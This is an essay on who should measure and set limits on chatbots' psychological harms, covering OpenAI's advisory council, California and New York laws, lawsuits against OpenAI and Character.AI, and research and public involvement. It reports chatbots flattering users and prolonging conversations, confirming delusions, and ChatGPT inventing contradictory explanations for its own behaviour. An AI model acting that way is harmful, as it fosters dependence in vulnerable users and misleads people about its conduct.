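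In January 2026, OpenAI briefed the council on "Adult Mode", a planned feature that would let ChatGPT produce erotica. The members unanimously opposed it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which draws on a *Wall Street Journal* report. They argued that it could make people emotionally dependent and that minors would get around the protections. OpenAI's age detection was mistaking about 12% of minors for adults, which would let in about 12 million of its roughly 100 million weekly users under 18. OpenAI postponed the launch indefinitely, but The Decoder reported that the company still intended to go ahead.

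It is hard to say whether OpenAI refused the advice. The council objected to the feature itself, and OpenAI kept the plan but changed the date. It might have changed the date anyway because of the age detection errors. The public learned about the objection only from a newspaper. Even without a veto, the council would be much more useful if OpenAI had to publish the council's advice with a reply to each objection.

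The dispute over erotica also shows the limits of expert advice. Psychologists may be able to find out whether erotica makes people dependent, but many adults would knowingly accept that risk, and a panel of researchers has no special authority to stop them.

### Legislators and regulators

Elected legislators have a better claim to settle questions like that one, and they can bind companies that would never set up a council. So far they have mostly told companies to protect users and asked for little measurement.

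California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. This definition may include general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. A company must have and publish a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. It must also remind users it knows are minors, at least every three hours, that they are talking to an AI. From July 2027, it must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times it referred users to a crisis service. The law requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal thoughts and lets injured users sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

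New York's AI companion law, which took effect in November 2025, requires companies to detect suicidal thoughts and refer people to help, and to tell all users regularly that they are not talking to a human. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, but companies don't have to report any figures.

In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven companies to explain how they measure, test and monitor their chatbots' negative effects on children and teenagers. The companies included OpenAI, Meta, Character.AI and xAI. This type of inquiry can reveal what companies already measure, but it does not set a standard.

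Congress has done less. The GUARD Act, a Senate bill introduced in October 2025, would make companies verify users' ages and keep minors away from AI companions. On November 30, 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) noted that there was still no federal law specifically requiring chatbot companies to test for harm to children. The advocacy group wants Congress to impose a duty of care, which would oblige companies to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harms to minors.

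| Law or proposal | Status | What a company must measure or report |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | In force, with reports due from July 2027 | Number of crisis referrals a year, and its procedures for suicidal thoughts |
| New York's companion law | In force | No figures, though it must detect suicidal thoughts |
| FTC inquiry | Orders sent in September 2025 | No new tests, but an account of its existing ones |
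| GUARD Act | Introduced in October 2025 | Users' ages |
| Duty of care | Proposed by Americans for Responsible Innovation | Results of safety tests for minors, which it must publish |

California's count of referrals is the only figure in the table that companies must already prepare to report, and it will be hard to interpret. Most of a detector's flags may be false alarms, so a company that turned every flag into a referral could mostly be counting people who didn't need one. A company that ignored everyone in trouble would report zero referrals. A rise in the count could mean that more users were suicidal, or only that the detector had changed.

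The state could make the referral count more useful by asking how many people used the product and having clinicians check a sample of conversations, including some that led to no referral. It could also ask what happened after a referral, since many users turn down the first suggestion of help.

These laws also follow the cases that reached the news, concentrating on suicide and children. Neither state's law requires a company to count how often its chatbot confirms a delusion. A duty of care would be more flexible, because it could cover delusions or dependence without a new list of harms each time. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites ChatGPT for Teens, which the nonprofit Common Sense Media rated an "unacceptable risk" in October 2026, partly because it didn't reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or professional. The group thinks mandatory assessments would probably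 have caught this before release. But its proposal would not help the man who suspects his neighbours, because he is an adult.

Legislators are sometimes willing to decide how much risk is too much. In 2025 California's legislature passed AB 1064, which would have kept children from using companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm, among other dangers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill because he feared it would amount to a ban on children's use of these chatbots. No study could have settled how much danger to accept in exchange for access, but voters can at least remove the officials who made that decision.

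### Courts

Before OpenAI formed its council, the parents of a 16-year-old sued the company in August 2025 over his suicide, in Raine v. OpenAI. They allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious his conversations had become, but that the company put engagement ahead of his safety and didn't end them (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI responded in November that ChatGPT had told him to seek help more than 100 times (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025). It also said that he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT did not cause his death.

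Both sides rely on something OpenAI detected or counted. The parents cite the detection as proof that the company knew of the danger, and OpenAI cites the repeated advice as proof that it responded. In a report under SB 243, a hundred referrals might all look like successes. It is better to ask whether the referrals helped at all, as the parents do in their lawsuit.

The case has moved slowly. In February, the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) joined it with 11 others for common management, which OpenAI supported and the boy's father opposed, and paused the cases until a trial judge took over. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman was still approving the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). No jury seems to have decided yet whether ChatGPT caused any of the harm. A separate federal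 suit over two deaths is going ahead after a judge declined in April to pause it, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

The cases against Character.AI started earlier and have gone further, though they have not produced a verdict either. A mother brought the first in 2024. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) describes how the judge let most of her claims proceed and rejected the company's argument that the constitutional right to free speech protects a chatbot's output. Character.AI and Google, a co-defendant, agreed to settle that case and several others in January 2026, which leaves open whether the chatbots caused the harm.

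In October 2026 Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, which normally halts lawsuits and makes injured people compete with other creditors for whatever money is left. Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that Disney has opened the bidding for a licence to the company's technology at $20 million. The threat of damages may therefore deter small companies least, including some that sell the riskiest products.

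Even without a verdict, a lawsuit can make a company count a harm it used to ignore. The plaintiffs start by connecting an injury to the product's design. In the coordinated cases, they say people became dependent on ChatGPT because of its persistent memory, humanlike manner, flattery, constant availability and tendency to prolong conversations. Engineers could measure or change each of these features.

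Each side must then hand over relevant records in discovery. The plaintiffs in San Francisco expect terabytes of data. If those records show that staff tested for a harm and found it, the company will struggle to call it unforeseeable. Under California law, a jury can also find a design defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits, and the jury may consider whether a safer design was feasible. If an older model responded better to suicidal users, that could be strong evidence that a safer design was feasible.

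Finally, when a company might owe millions for each case, its managers and insurers want to know how many cases to expect, so someone has to count them. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) already tells AI developers and their counsel to follow the coordinated cases with "laser focus".

Liability can also discourage companies from measuring harms, because a bad test result may become evidence against the company that ran the test. Ignorance is only a partial defence, since a company can be liable for dangers it should have known about. But a cautious lawyer might still prefer not to have the result in writing. A law requiring every company to run the same tests would remove much of the temptation to avoid testing.

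*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits that eight state attorneys general also filed against the company on October 14, after a similar one from Florida in June. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were harmful, with examples including suicide, delusions, dangerous medical advice and damage to critical thinking. The last of these is a cognitive harm, a category that none of the release rules include but that has now reached a court. If these suits succeed, companies will need better evidence for their safety claims or will make fewer of them.

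In March 2026, juries in New Mexico and California found social media companies liable for harm to minors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026). Researchers still disagree about how much social media harms teenagers in general, but a jury only has to decide whether a company is responsible for harm to the people in the case.

Courts are poorly suited to setting a general limit. A jury hears from an injured person and rarely from anyone the chatbot helped. Nine state courts will consider many of the same claims against OpenAI and could reach different answers. People also sue over serious injuries they can trace to a product, so a student who never learned to write an essay because they relied on a chatbot probably wouldn't sue.

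### Health bodies and researchers

The empirical question belongs most naturally to researchers, provided that they can get the data and the money to study it. In January 2026 more than 30 experts in AI, mental health and policy discussed what to do at an online workshop that the Delft University of Technology organised with support from the World Health Organization. WHO's *Towards responsible AI for mental health and well-being* (2026) lists their three recommendations:

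- governments, health systems and industry should treat the use of generative AI as a public mental health concern, including tools that nobody designed for mental health;
- impact assessments and monitoring of AI should cover mental health, from short-term clinical measures to long-term outcomes such as emotional dependence;
- mental health experts and people with lived experience, including young people, should help design AI tools for mental health support.

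These are the workshop's recommendations, and WHO's support doesn't make them binding on its member states. The second recommendation would add dependence to the list of things to measure without setting a threshold for how much is too much, which is about as far as the evidence goes. One participant added that "we need independent investments to test these effects".

Independence is hard to find. The psychologist Zak Stein founded the AI Psychological Research Coalition, which set out seven research areas in October 2026. According to SmarterArticles, it grew out of conversations a year earlier between Stein, fellow psychologist Mitch Prinstein, the Human Change Foundation and Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology. Fairplay (2026), which campaigns to protect children from technology companies, announced in February that it was joining. The group was then called the AI Psychological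 Harms Research Coalition, but has since dropped "Harms" from its name.

The coalition describes itself in its literature review as "a joint effort to bridge research and advocacy". It also plans to help research teams and policy groups with public relations. The Future of Life Institute, a partner in its October conference, campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The Social Media Victims Law Center, which also participated, represents plaintiffs in the coordinated cases against OpenAI, so it has a direct interest in research that finds harm.

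The coalition's research could still be sound. Campaigners may pay for studies that companies would rather not do, and the University of North Carolina is also a backer. But people already convinced of a harm may look for it in ways that are bound to find it. For example, the coalition collects anonymous stories from adults who noticed "significant changes in behavior, mood, or relationships" in themselves or someone they know after long use of a chatbot. Such stories are useful mainly for suggesting what to study.

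Other funding has similar problems. The Berkman Klein Center's *Announcing AI and Youth Safety Research Initiative* (2026) describes Harvard research supported by a Common Sense Media fund. Common Sense Media also publishes chatbot ratings. OpenAI took part in the largest trial of ChatGPT's effects on loneliness.

One partial solution is for people with opposite expectations to agree on a study's design before seeing results. OpenAI's council initially included Andrew Przybylski, whose research found only very small links between screen use and teenagers' wellbeing. If he and Prinstein designed a trial together, neither side could easily dismiss the result.

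Researchers also need data that only companies have. In *Questions for the Record for Dr. Mitch Prinstein* (2025), written answers to a US Senate committee, Prinstein says the most powerful research would link people's chatbot use to their health records or survey answers, with full consent and privacy protection. Researchers could then see whether distress or heavy use came first. But people who agreed to share such private records might differ from other users.

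### Users and the public

The philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson argued in "AI safety on whose terms?", a 2023 editorial in *Science*, that no group of experts, least of all technologists alone, should decide which risks count and whose values a safe AI should follow. They wanted a public debate on those questions and on whether companies should be trying to build the most powerful systems at all.

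Marsh, in *Missed Opportunities to Address Real Risks*, makes a related complaint about the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in 2023. He argues that attention tends to bring power, and that governments should counterbalance interests that already have plenty of money. Technology companies spent €113 million lobbying the EU in a year, while one of the main funds for European civil society groups working on AI spent about €2 million. These figures compare a whole industry with a single fund, but the real gap is probably still very large.

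Marsh suggests that national AI safety institutes look for ways to involve citizens in decisions. One of his examples is Collective Constitutional AI, an experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project. About 1,000 Americans proposed principles for a chatbot and voted on each other's proposals, and Anthropic then trained a model on the principles that won wide support. The experiment showed that a company can turn public opinion into training instructions. But people can easily agree that a chatbot should be honest and kind, and participants didn't vote on how many bad replies they would tolerate.

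His other example, a citizens' assembly, is better suited to that kind of choice. Randomly selected members of the public hear evidence from several sides and discuss it for days before making recommendations. This is slow and expensive, and whoever picks the witnesses could easily steer a group that knows little about the subject.

People with lived experience of mental illness may also notice harms that designers overlook, such as an unexplained refusal that makes an anxious person worse. The Pan American Health Organization's *New WHO guidance calls for urgent transformation of mental health policies* reports that WHO wants them involved in planning mental health policy. But a panel will mostly attract people who are well enough to attend and know that something went wrong. The man who is certain about his neighbours would see no reason to join, although someone who had recovered from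 a similar delusion might speak for people like him.

Users can also lose influence much earlier, when a company decides how to sort their conversations. Tomoko Mitsuoka, an independent researcher in Tokyo, argues this in *Why AI Safety's Measurement Frameworks Are Blind to the Risks Already Happening*. She points to OpenAI's 2025 study of how people use ChatGPT, which sorted messages into asking (49%), doing (40%) and expressing (11%). The study had no category for users who report a failure or ask the system to account for one. In her view, this makes such criticism "unmeasurable" and keeps it out of policy discussions.

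Her own example began when ChatGPT switched to a masculine Japanese pronoun mid-conversation. When she asked why, it gave three contradictory explanations, including that she was female. She calls this "structural gaslighting". She also says that Apart Research, which runs AI safety hackathons, told her that her evidence was qualitative and didn't fit its computational models. She treated that response as more evidence of the same pattern.

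A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where she reposted the essay, thought it raised a real concern but overstated the case. Language models often invent reasons for their own behaviour because they have no special access to what produced it. They also have much less Japanese text to learn from than English, so poor Japanese doesn't show that a company neglected Japanese speakers on purpose. The commenter didn't accept that such failures predict catastrophes from more capable systems. And a rejection could be treated as proof of any theory, true or false. The commenter suggested a controlled comparison between languages, with raters who didn't know what the study was testing.

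Mitsuoka conceded the points about catastrophe and Apart Research. She defended her use of single cases and explained that by "gaslighting" she meant an effect of the system's design, not an intention.

Her narrower point about categories still holds, with one correction. OpenAI's three shares add up to 100%, so a complaint probably does get counted, but as a question or an expression of feeling, and a reader of the totals can't tell it was a complaint. Psychological harm could be hidden the same way if a company filed a man's talk about his neighbours under "asking for advice". A company could reduce the problem by regularly giving outside researchers a sample of conversations, with users' consent, and letting them sort it without the company's categories. The researchers should work in several languages, because a list based on English conversations may miss what goes wrong in Japanese.

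### Who should answer which question

Researchers should use companies' data to estimate how much damage a chatbot's behaviour does, and people with lived experience should help decide what to look for. Elected legislators, or a regulator answerable to them, should set a limit on how much damage is acceptable. Courts can compensate people who are still harmed, and can expose records that a company kept private. Companies would run the tests and apply the limit, as they already do with legal limits on other products.

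GPT-5.6 Sol could have been a good case for a citizens' assembly, which could have discussed whether to release the model, hold it back, or release it but keep the old one for conversations about self-harm. No assembly could meet for every release, since OpenAI now launches a new model almost every month. It would have to recommend a general rule, such as how much worse a new model must perform on self-harm before its launch is delayed. A regulator could then adopt or reject the rule in public.

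The two questions can't be fully separated, because someone also has to decide how much evidence is enough. Prinstein (2025) told a Senate subcommittee that "we don't need to wait for long-term studies to act" to protect young people. He may well be right, but psychology alone can't show it. Acting too early may take away a chatbot that was helping lonely teenagers, while waiting for a ten-year study may mean that a generation grows up with a harmful chatbot. A legislature that sets a limit should therefore also say how strong the evidence of harm must be before the limit applies, and that standard could reasonably differ for children and adults.
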